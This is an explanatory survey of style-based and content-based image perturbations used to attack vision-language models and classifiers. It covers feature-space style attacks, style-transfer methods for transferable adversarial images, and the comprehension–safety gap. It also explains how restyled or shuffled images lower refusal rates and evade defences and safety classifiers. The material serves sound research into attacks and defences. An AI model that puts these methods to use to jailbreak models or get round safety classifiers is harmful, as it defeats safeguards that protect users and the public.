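# Style-based and content-based image perturbations in attacks on multimodal models and in defences

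## Style, content and the kinds of image attack

An image perturbation is a deliberate change to a picture, made to alter what an AI model does with it. The models discussed here are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, or match images with text. A perturbation can change the picture's content, which is the objects, people, actions and written words in it. It can also keep the content and change the style, which is how the picture renders that content through medium, texture, colour, lighting and tone. A photograph of a kitchen knife and a watercolour of the same knife have the same content but different styles.

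Style changes are awkward to defend against because a restyled picture looks clearly different from the original, yet most people would expect a model to give the same answer to both. Whether VLMs do so, and whether they still refuse what they refused before, depends partly on how they are built.

### Inside a vision-language model

A VLM that answers in text usually has three parts. The vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The connector, or projector, converts each embedding into the format that the third part, a language model, uses for words. The language model takes the converted patches and the user's question as a single sequence and generates an answer. *LatentLens* (2026) describes this as a common way of turning a language model into a VLM.

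The parts of a multimodal model can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters and no vision of its own. They trained only the projector between the two, which had 50 million parameters. The combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images, compared with 42.3% on the same questions without the images.

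Lee and colleagues also looked at where recognition happens. A simple classifier using only the projector's output separated an object's patches from the background with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. All 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03 to that score. So most of the recognition happens before the language model, and if a perturbation misleads the encoder, later layers are unlikely to correct the mistake.

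Information about style can also reach the language model. Training the projector on 1,000 examples from the study's art-style task raised accuracy on that task from 53.8% to 76.9%, with the encoder and the language model both frozen. The encoder must already have carried the information, but the untuned projector had not passed it on in a form the language model could use.

The other kind of VLM only matches images with texts. CLIP, the best-known example, represents both in one shared numerical space, where a picture is close to its caption, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in their survey of attacks and defences, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026).

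### Where safety sits

Part of a VLM's safety comes from developers training the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a behaviour added to whatever the model knows, so a model may "*know*, *see*, and yet still *refuse* to speak" (*When Safety Overrides Vision*, 2026). Because understanding and refusing are separate abilities, an altered input can also produce a comprehension–safety gap, in which the model still understands the input but no longer refuses it.

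Refusal training seems quite sensitive to form. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Gatys and Palaskar (2026) assembled 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair differed only in whether they asked for an answer in words or for a point or box marked on the image. Averaged over five VLMs, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the points and boxes, depending on the domain, and a system prompt about safety did not close the gap. The study varied the form of the output, but there is no obvious reason why refusal training should cope better with a change in the style of the input.

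Some evidence also suggests that the image channel is weaker to begin with. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) cites earlier work on safety tuning that reported weaker alignment on image inputs. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of three VLMs with their underlying language models, in which visual training had eroded the earlier safety training.

The rest of the protection comes from safety classifiers, which are separate models that label an input or output as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents one of these, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. It classifies a prompt's text and image together, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and lists which of 14 default categories of harm the prompt violates. Meta warns that it is not meant for classifying images alone and does not support AI-generated images. Llama Guard 4 also shares its vision encoder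 with two of the models it protects, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, so an image that misleads either the classifier or the protected model may well mislead the other.

Companies usually combine the two. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a trained refusal boundary, which the company can make more conservative for users it has flagged as high risk, and monitoring as an additional layer. For its image generator, OpenAI checks the request before generation starts, screens any images the user supplies, and checks the finished picture before showing it.

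### The vocabulary of attacks

The classic image attack adds faint noise. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard definition: the attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, under the condition

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small budget and p fixes how to measure the size of the change. With p = ∞ the budget caps the change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may touch every pixel a little. With p = 0 it caps the number of values the attacker may touch at all.

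Style changes do not fit this definition. Changing a street scene from noon to dusk greatly alters nearly every pixel, so the new image is far outside any small budget, though it plainly shows the same street. A defence that guarantees stable answers within ε therefore gives no guarantee for this kind of change.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test items, on which an attack achieves its aim. For jailbreaks, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as

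ASR = (1/n) Σ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ)),

where x̃ᵢ is the i-th altered request, M(x̃ᵢ) is the model's response, and E is 1 if an evaluator judges the response unsafe and 0 otherwise.

To use the formula, researchers must decide what E counts and how many tries an attacker gets. A partial answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance, so *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* checks its automatic judge against human labels. In some of their tests, Feng and colleagues count a request as a success if any one of several altered versions works, which gives a higher number than a single try would.

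A low attack success rate can also come with too many refusals of harmless requests. Across ten audio models, a defensive system prompt cut the average success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%.

Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume that the attacker cannot see inside the target model. Such an attacker can prepare the image on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and then try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack transfers. Jain and colleagues recount an experiment in which images prepared on surrogate vision encoders led Google's chatbot Bard to misdescribe them. One reason attacks transfer, according to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), is that many systems are built on the same open encoders. However, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable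 Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, find that image patterns tuned on a single surrogate tend to overfit to it and fail on other models.

### Style as a statistic

"Style" has been loose so far. Two definitions make it precise, and they do not quite agree.

One comes from style transfer, the technique of redrawing one picture in the manner of another. An image network contains many feature channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, and its output is a grid of activations, numbers that show how strongly the pattern is present at each position. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, treat the style of a picture as two numbers per channel: the mean μ of the activations over all positions, and their spread σ, the standard deviation. To give a content picture x the style of a picture y, they compute for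 each channel

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y).

If a channel has only two positions, with activations 1 and 3, its mean is 2 and its spread is 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread gives −1 and 1. If the style picture has mean 5 and spread 2 in this channel, multiplying by 2 gives −2 and 2, and adding 5 gives 3 and 7. The channel now has the style picture's mean and spread, but the second position is still the stronger, which preserves the content picture's layout. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted activations back into an image.

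Huang and Belongie explain the idea using the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average activation in that channel, and the formula sets the photograph's average to match.

They also tested whether these statistics capture more than contrast, which was the existing explanation for why this kind of normalisation helps style transfer. Normalisation still gave a large benefit after they evened out the contrast of all the training images. When they first converted all the images to one style, most of the benefit disappeared, as expected if normalisation works by removing style.

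The definition counts some content as style. For example, a channel that responds to fur will have a higher average in a picture of a dog than in a picture of a car, and that difference is content. Huang and Belongie themselves call style and content only "somewhat separable".

### Style as whatever may change

The other definition comes from the theory of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. A common method is to alter a copy of a picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it (an "augmentation"), and train the network to give both versions similar embeddings. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) asked what such a network learns.

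Content and style can be defined formally by assuming that a function f renders every picture x from a hidden description z, so that x = f(z). The description has two blocks, z = (c, s). Content is c, the block that an augmentation leaves unchanged, and style is s, the block that it may change. This definition of style does not refer to brushstrokes or colour.

They then prove that training can recover the content block. In the version closest to practice, the network g minimises

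E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the altered copy and E is the average over pairs. The first term pulls the two embeddings together. The second, the entropy H, rewards embeddings that spread out, and so rules out the trivial solution of giving every picture the same one. Any network that reaches the minimum holds all the information about the content and nothing else, up to an invertible relabelling. The heart of the proof is short. If the embedding depended on style anywhere, then some augmentations would change it, and the first term could not be zero.

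The assumptions carry a good deal of the weight:

- The rendering function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, so no two descriptions produce the same picture.
- Every description has positive probability density, apart from a negligible set.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing under augmentation, and can move freely in a small region around its old value.
- The network has as many output dimensions as there are content variables.
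- There is unlimited data, and training finds the true minimum.

On the other hand, the theorem does not require style to be independent of content, which earlier results of this kind generally did.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, trained networks on different augmentations, and tested how well a simple classifier could identify the object's class from the embedding. The classifier scored 0.42 with colour distortion alone, 0.14 with small crops alone, which is no better than random guessing among seven classes, and 1.00 with both together. Rotating the image was meant to vary only the object's orientation, but it also changed the object's position. They conclude that the choice of augmentation implicitly determines what counts as content and style.

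That conclusion matters for attacks because the theorem gives no assurance about image changes left out of the augmentations. A network trained to ignore crops and colour shifts may still be affected when a scene is rendered in oil paint or lit by candlelight.

### Four kinds of change

With these definitions it is possible to sort image attacks by what they change.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays | Example |
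|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel noise | Pixel values, by too little to notice | Everything a person sees | Faint noise makes a model misdescribe a photograph |
| Content change | Objects, people, actions or written words | The style, if the attacker wishes | Written instructions appear inside the picture |
| Structural change | The arrangement of the parts | The parts themselves | The picture's patches change places |
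| Style change | Medium, texture, colour, lighting or tone | Objects, people, actions and words | A photograph becomes a watercolour |

Noise and written words are the longest-established kinds of image attack. *StructBreak* (2026) names them as the main categories of multimodal jailbreak and reports that both have become less effective. Written words work much less well on frontier models, which read text in images more reliably and have defences against such attacks. Noise often fails to transfer between models, and ordinary image compression can disrupt it. Content changes also include depicted figures. For example, Chen and colleagues describe using a picture of a character that the model is told to play.

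Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied structural changes in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*. They found that models still understood harmful requests when text or image patches were shuffled, but refused them less often. This is a clear case of the comprehension–safety gap.

Style changes range from edits that keep a product or person recognisably the same to add-on modules that restyle the images in an existing jailbreak. Mild changes may do little harm to a model's ordinary competence. Lee and colleagues found no clear overall loss of accuracy when they moderately changed the brightness, saturation or noise of MMMU-Pro images. An extreme brightness change lowered accuracy by 17 points, and extreme noise lowered it by 21. But MMMU-Pro consists of exam questions, so these results show how well a model understands altered images, not whether it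 responds to them safely.

Jain and colleagues instead sort attacks by the attacker's goal. Integrity attacks make a model give wrong outputs, safety attacks make it answer requests it should refuse, control attacks make it follow someone else's instructions, and poisoning attacks corrupt it during training. Of the 65 works they cover, 20 are on integrity, 21 on safety, 14 on control and 11 on poisoning, with one work counted twice. Fifty-eight of the 65 involve images or video.

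The two schemes group attacks differently. A restyled picture that makes a model misname an animal is an integrity attack, and one that gets a harmful request answered is a safety attack. Sorting by goal is probably better for assessing damage, but it scatters the evidence on style because the survey has no heading for style at any level. Restyled images would be grouped with pixel noise in one family and, in another, with transformations that take an input outside the training distribution. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models (a type of image generator), sorts attacks by the kind of target and the role of the generator, and it does not treat style as a separate category either.

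Feng and colleagues draw a similar distinction for speech, separating the semantic layer of an audio attack (the words) from the acoustic layer (accent, emotion and other features of delivery).

### Where the line blurs

Changing an image's style does not always preserve its content, contrary to the fourth row of the table. A drawing can be too sparse for the object to be recognisable. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (Kim and Han, 2023) reports results on DomainNet, a collection of 586,475 images of 345 kinds of thing in six media. A standard network correctly named 57.9% of photographs and 12.5% of quick drawings when it had not trained on the medium being tested. A larger network scored 6.6 points higher on photographs and 0.6 points higher on quick drawings. Unfamiliar style must explain part of the gap between the two media. Very likely, another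 part arises because a few hasty lines do not show whether the thing is a dog or a horse, and accuracy figures alone cannot separate these causes. Any claim that a model failed because of style needs a check that people, or the model itself, can still recognise what the picture shows.

When an image contains written words, the words are content, and their size, angle and sharpness are style. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) finds that the success of attacks using written words varies with how the words are rendered. Enough blur also removes the content, because the words can no longer be read.

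Genre can also change how a viewer interprets the same content. A viewer takes a knife fight in a children's comic as a story, but the same fight in a still from a security camera as evidence. The mathematics allows for dependence between style and content. In one simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, style depended on content. The learned content embedding held nearly all of the content, as expected from the theorem, but it also predicted style with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be perfect prediction), up from 0.37 in an otherwise identical simulation without that dependence.

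A model that answers differently about a comic and a security-camera still of the same scene is not necessarily wrong, since it may have read the genre correctly. The difference is a safety failure only if answering the request would do the same harm in either style, as with a request for working instructions.

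## Attacks that shift feature statistics in image classifiers

A change of style can mislead a model only if the model relies on style to recognise things. Research on this began with image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list.

### A cat with elephant skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape and the texture both indicate the label "cat". To find out which of the two a classifier uses, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 categories, and used only pictures that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. They then redrew the objects with the textures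 using style transfer, which produced 1,280 images. The best-known image shows a cat with elephant skin.

People and classifiers both assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (a type that builds its answer from small local patterns), had a shape bias of 22.1%, and the other three classifiers had between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50 labelled the cat an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three guesses.

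The training pictures seem to be a large part of why image classifiers rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs to noise, changed contrast and most other distortions, though not to blur. The network trained on photographs had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of photographs but only 16.4% of repainted pictures. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6% on photographs, even though it had never trained on them.

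### Doubts about the test

The cue-conflict test has since drawn much criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, and often carries over pieces of outline from its source image. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

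Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture, but 28% when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On these figures, older classifiers such as ResNet-50 depend mostly on local shape. People kept 98% and 76% in the same tests, and CLIP's vision encoder came closest to them, at 95% and 76%.

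The shape-bias score also has a flaw, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture right in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that gets them right in 80% and 20%, even though the first model recognises very little. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet classifiers answer with any of their labels instead of only the 16 categories, the classifiers named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. On a new set of cleaner images, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost no preference.

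The claim that classifiers rely mainly on texture is less certain than its fame suggests. But removing texture still lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy by a fifth while barely affecting people's, and that difference is enough for an attacker to use.

### Shape and texture in vision-language models

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) applies the cue-conflict test to VLMs that answer in text. When the models had to pick one of the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. Most scored higher than a common CLIP encoder used alone, which scored roughly 60%. VLMs therefore classify by shape more often than by texture, but much less consistently than people do.

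Many of these VLMs contain a CLIP encoder, so Gavrikov and colleagues compared models with their own encoders. The full model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower than the encoder's to 7.4 points higher, so the language model evidently does more than pass on the encoder's classification. For three models, they also measured the model's confidence in each option, and nearly all of it went to a single option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. They conclude that the encoder supplies both cues and that the language model effectively drops one.

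The wording of a question can change, to a limited extent, whether a multimodal model classifies an image by shape or texture. An automated search for wordings moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search used the same images as the final measurement, so this range is probably wider than a user would get on new images. Moving models towards texture was generally easier than moving them towards shape, and questions that stressed shape often gave much the same results as neutral ones. Telling a model to look at shape is therefore unlikely to be much of a defence against misleading styles. Shape bias is also hard to change in people. It was still about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape.

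A model that prefers shape may still be poor at recognising things by shape alone. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 newer VLMs on plain silhouettes. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named 84.55% of a set of ImageNet objects in full colour but 17.12% in silhouette. GPT-4.1's accuracy on Pokémon characters fell from 78.97% in full colour to 49.48% in silhouette.

Some of Baranwal and colleagues' results do not fit their description of this collapse as universal. On a collection of thin objects, the average accuracy of 16 open models hardly changed (47.5% in colour and 46.5% in silhouette), and Claude Haiku 4.5 named about 27% of the Pokémon in both conditions. Loss of texture can explain only part of the drop, because a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every contour inside the outline, and the test shrank each silhouette to at most 200 pixels across.

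### Adding language to a classifier's training

CLIP learned from captions, which may be why it is closer to people than most classifiers are. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary classifier can get some of this benefit without captions. Their explicit method uses a language model to turn a written description of each class into an embedding. It then trains the classifier to represent two pictures as similarly as the language model represents their classes, so that cats end up nearer to tigers than to trucks. Their implicit method places a frozen part of a language model between the vision encoder and the final classification layer.

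With either method, accuracy fell less than the ordinary classifier's as the images became more heavily stylised, and answers on cue-conflict images shifted from texture towards shape. On ImageNet-R, which shows objects in forms such as cartoons, paintings and sculptures, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 15.0% with the explicit method and to 12.1% with the implicit one, though both classifiers still got most of the images wrong.

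The meaning of the descriptions seems to matter. In one test, a classifier learned to classify pictures in six media, one medium after another. Correct descriptions raised its accuracy from 24.2% to 27.7%, while descriptions assigned to the wrong classes raised it only to 24.8%.

Relying less on texture did not always make classifiers more resistant to faint adversarial noise. The explicit method helped at every strength of noise, but the implicit method did worse than ordinary training against weak noise and better against strong noise. It is also unclear how much VLMs would gain. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, explicit guidance added 9 points to a ResNet-50 but only 1.4 to a vision transformer, the kind of network most VLMs use as their encoder.

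### The feature-space attack

Unlike these tests, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) tuned styles to fool a particular model. The work is now dated because it attacked a kind of classifier that VLMs have largely replaced, and much of it used tiny pictures of house numbers (SVHN) or of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). It is still a very clear example of an attack on style statistics.

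The attack uses the definition of style from AdaIN, the style-transfer formula in which style is the mean and spread of each feature channel. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, made from the first layers of an existing image network, turns the picture into channels of activations.
2. The attack rescales the mean and the spread of each channel by a limited amount.
3. A decoder turns the altered activations back into a picture.
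4. The target classifier labels the picture. The attack uses the classifier's gradients, which show how each adjustment would change the answer, to find a more damaging rescaling, and then repeats the process.

For an activation B in a channel c with mean μ_c, the rescaled value is

B′ = exp(s_c) · (B − μ_c) + exp(m_c) · μ_c, where |s_c| ≤ ε and |m_c| ≤ ε.

The first factor stretches or shrinks the spread, and the second raises or lowers the mean. If ε is ln 1.25, for example, each factor must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The channel in the AdaIN example has activations 1 and 3 and a mean of 2. A spread factor of 1.2 and a mean factor of 0.9 change the activations to 0.6 and 3.0, which again preserves the layout.

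To keep the result looking natural, the search penalizes pictures whose features stray from the intended ones, and the decoder is trained beforehand on pairs of pictures from the same class. This training assumes that two pictures of a truck, for example, have the same content and differ only in style.

That assumption does not always hold, because two pictures of trucks can also differ in the model of truck, the viewpoint and the background. Xu and colleagues report that changes to the means mostly affected the background and overall colour, while changes to the spreads tended to affect the object's shape and relative colours. When they used deeper layers of the encoder, outlines and textures changed too. The attack therefore changes mostly style, but also some content.

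### Success rates and human ratings

The attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every picture tested. To check whether the altered pictures looked natural, Xu and colleagues showed people an original and its altered version side by side for three seconds and asked which was more realistic. People picked the altered version 41.9% of the time on average, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Because the question was about realism rather than what the picture showed, the study does not establish that people would still give every altered picture its original label.

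In their main test, Xu and colleagues attacked classifiers with defences designed for pixel noise. Most of these defences use adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked pictures with their correct labels. One of the defences, Pixel-DP, has a mathematical guarantee. The table gives the accuracy they measured for each defended classifier, in per cent.

| Dataset and defence | Original pictures | Noise attack | Decoded without attack | Feature-space attack |
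|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| CIFAR-10, Pixel-DP | 44.3 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training with feature denoising | 51.25 | 12.50 | 54.00 | 1.25 |

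The column for decoded pictures is a control. These pictures went through the encoder and decoder with no change to their statistics, and accuracy on them barely fell or rose. The damage therefore comes from the altered means and spreads, not from flaws in the decoder.

"The Odds are Odd", a detector that looks for signs of tampering in a classifier's activations, did no better than the defences against feature-space attacks. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.61% of images attacked with noise but only 0.04% of those attacked in feature space. On ImageNet, it flagged 25.30% of the feature-space attacks, but also 19.20% of ordinary images.

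These failures may occur because training against noise does not teach a network to ignore style. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in the balance between shape and texture after adversarial training when they tested with cleaner images, although the older cue-conflict images had suggested a large shift towards shape.

Xu and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their own altered pictures, which lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 73.3%.

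### Why a pixel guarantee does not apply

Defences like Pixel-DP guarantee the same label only for altered images within a distance ε of the original. Adversarial training provides no such guarantee, but it also focuses on images within such a limit.

Against the CIFAR-10 classifier with standard adversarial training, the feature-space attack changed some pixel values by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The noise attack changed pixel values by at most about 0.03.

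Raising the limit to 0.27 does not work, because any picture whose pixel values all lie between 0.23 and 0.77 could then become a uniform grey square. The guarantee would require the classifier to give all such pictures the same label as the grey square. At a limit of 0.5, every possible picture would need the same label.

The ImageNet results show that a cap on the change to any one pixel cannot separate harmless pictures from harmful ones. When pictures were decoded without an attack, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.88, and accuracy was 54%. With the feature-space attack, the largest change was 0.86, and accuracy was 1.25%.

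Xu and colleagues measured distance in features and found that their attack images were about as far from the originals as noise-attacked images were. But before measuring, they removed each channel's mean and spread, which are the quantities the attack changes. Their measure therefore tracks content and misses most of the style change. A guarantee that covered style would need a distance for style itself and a judgement about how far style can move before an image's meaning changes.

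### From classifiers to vision-language models

VLMs probably recognise restyled objects better than the classifiers of 2018 or 2020 did. CLIP's encoder kept 95% of its accuracy without texture, and every version of CLIP that Kim and colleagues tested on their images favoured shape. But this evidence concerns ordinary style changes, not ones an attacker has searched for.

Different kinds of robustness often do not go together. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Among versions without adversarial training, a stronger shape bias was associated with moderately better recognition of sketches, artistic renditions and stylised photographs, but not with resistance to other distortions or to adversarial noise. Across all 48 versions, a stronger shape bias was associated with lower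 accuracy on ordinary photographs. Resistance to adversarial noise was unrelated to most other benchmarks, so a model that recognises paintings well may still fail on an image that an attacker has tuned against it.

Tests since 2020 have expanded to VLMs and more kinds of task. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests VLMs on classifying images, marking out objects in them and answering questions about them, all under difficult natural variation. It finds that a form of adversarial training, and removing some of a model's attention heads (the components that relate parts of an input to one another), can improve robustness, though often while making performance worse elsewhere. These tasks still measure whether the model's answer is correct, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

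In the cue-conflict study of VLMs, GPT-4V refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 multiple-choice questions, about 10%, while the other models refused less than 1%. The task was only to name what the pictures showed, such as cats, clocks and trucks. The style of the images may have caused the refusals, but Gavrikov and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4V refused the same question about ordinary photographs. Refusals do not affect a model's shape-bias score.

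Better recognition of restyled images could even help an attacker, because a jailbreak that uses such an image is useful only if the model still understands it. A VLM has a comprehension–safety gap if it recognises a weapon equally well in a photograph and a watercolour but refuses less reliably when shown the watercolour.

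## Style transfer as an aid to attacks on unknown models

The feature-space attack needed the target classifier's gradients, which outsiders cannot get from a commercial model, so they usually prepare the image on a surrogate model instead. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed using style to make such images transfer better in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*. Their Style Transfer Method (STM) is an early style-based add-on module, meaning a general component that an attacker can combine with many existing attacks, called base attacks, to strengthen them.

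### Restyled copies

An attack usually fools its surrogate with almost every image, but fools other models less often. STM is based on an analogy with training. A network trained on too narrow a set of pictures learns the quirks of that set and does badly on new pictures. Noise tuned on one surrogate similarly tends to depend on that surrogate's quirks, so it works poorly against new models.

Varying the pictures is one remedy for narrow training, and it also helps attacks. An input transformation alters the picture before each gradient calculation, for example by resizing it, shifting it, changing its brightness or mixing in part of another photograph. Noise that works on all the altered copies is more likely to work on another model. Because the transformation affects only this step, it can be added to almost any gradient-based attack.

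Ge and colleagues noticed that most input transformations turn a photograph into another photograph. Networks trained on photographs often fail on paintings or sketches, which is called domain bias. They hypothesized that a similar bias separates one model from another, so noise prepared only on photographs overfits to the surrogate's image domain. If so, using copies in other styles should make the noise more general.

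STM works as follows:

1. A style-transfer network redraws the current attack image in several random styles.
2. The method blends each restyled copy with the original photograph and adds some random noise.
3. It calculates the surrogate's gradient for each blend and averages the results.
4. It uses the average to adjust the attack image slightly, keeps the total change within the budget ε, and repeats the process.

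The averaged gradient is

ḡ = (1/N) Σ ∇J(γx + (1 − γ)sᵢ + rᵢ, y),

where x is the original, sᵢ is the i-th restyled copy, rᵢ is the random noise, γ is the original's share of the blend, and J measures the surrogate's error on the correct label y.

The method then discards the restyled copies. The finished attack image is the original photograph plus bounded noise, in the original style. But attacks that relight a scene or add a style module to an existing jailbreak give the target model the restyled image. A filter for unusual styles would not detect an STM image, but a guarantee that answers stay stable within a given pixel distance does apply to STM, provided that distance is at least as large as the attacker's budget.

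### Results on image classifiers

Ge and colleagues tested STM on 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible collection and counted every wrong label as a success. They used four classifiers as surrogates, one at a time, and tested the perturbed images on the other three and on three adversarially trained networks. The closest competitor was S²IM, an input transformation that alters a picture's frequency components. The table shows average percentage success rates on the unseen models.

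| Surrogate | STM, ordinary classifiers | S²IM, ordinary classifiers | STM, adversarially trained | S²IM, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 60.9 | 49.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 53.8 | 50.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 70.8 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 49.8 | 43.0 |

STM was only slightly better than S²IM on ordinary classifiers, and with one surrogate it was no better. Most of its advantage was on the adversarially trained networks, where it led by about 7.5 points on average.

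The comparison may have favoured STM, because Ge and colleagues had fine-tuned the style-transfer network so that four classifiers could still recognise its output, and three of them (Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101) were also targets in these tests. This probably made little difference. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, STM led S²IM by 3.3 points on Inception-v4 and 4.7 points on ResNet-101, but also by 3.4 points on Inception-ResNet-v2, which was not used in the fine-tuning.

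Preparing the images on three surrogate models at once raised STM's average success rate on five unseen models to 90.3%, compared with 85.4% for S²IM. These images also defeated eight further defences 82.0% of the time on average, compared with 72.4% for S²IM. With JPEG compression, 91.5% of the attacks still succeeded. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against pixel changes up to a certain distance, but it failed on 70.6% of the images, either because the noise exceeded that distance or because the classifier was wrong to begin with.

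STM also worked better when combined with other input transformations. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, STM alone had an average attack success rate of 78.0% across the seven models tested, including the surrogate. Adding random resizing and padding raised this to 83.2%, adding shifts to 83.6%, and adding brightness changes to 84.4%. S²IM improved with the same additions but stayed 2.6 to 3.9 points behind STM.

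### How much of the gain comes from style

Restyling a picture may cause the surrogate to misclassify it, which makes the surrogate's gradient a poor guide. Six classifiers correctly labelled an average of 91.5% of the original photographs, but only 30.5% of the restyled copies. Fine-tuning the style-transfer network raised accuracy on the copies to 50.6%, and blending the copies with the originals raised it to 81.6%.

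The attack's success rate rose along with this accuracy. Ge and colleagues prepared images on Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4. The success rate was 49.7% with random noise but no restyling, 57.8% with restyling added, 71.9% with fine-tuning as well, and 90.8% once blending was also included. Restyling added 8 points, while fine-tuning and blending, which keep the content recognisable, added another 33.

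In a later benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested each category under common conditions. They warn that many earlier studies left strong competitors out of their comparisons. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, STM averaged 73.0% over eight ordinary classifiers (including the surrogate) and five defences, ranking fifth among 19 input transformations. The best method, OPS, reached 91.2%, though it also makes random changes to the surrogate model. Two of the benchmark's authors had worked on STM, so the benchmark is unlikely to be biased against it.

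The benchmark results also suggest that much of STM's strength comes from averaging over several copies, whatever their style. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the picture, averaged 49.6%. A related method that averages over several resized copies reached 68.1%, only about 5 points below STM. Two of the methods that scored slightly higher than STM change a picture's geometry, one by warping it and the other by shuffling and rotating blocks of it. Style is evidently a useful source of variety, but these results give little reason to think that leaving the domain of photographs has a special effect.

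STM's advantage against adversarial training also looks less general than it did in 2023. STM succeeded on 49.0% of images against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, but even the weakest attacks succeeded on about 40%, presumably because that model mislabels many unaltered pictures. Against ViT, a vision transformer like the encoders in most VLMs, STM's success rate was 56.7%, compared with 88% to 90% against the three unseen convolutional networks.

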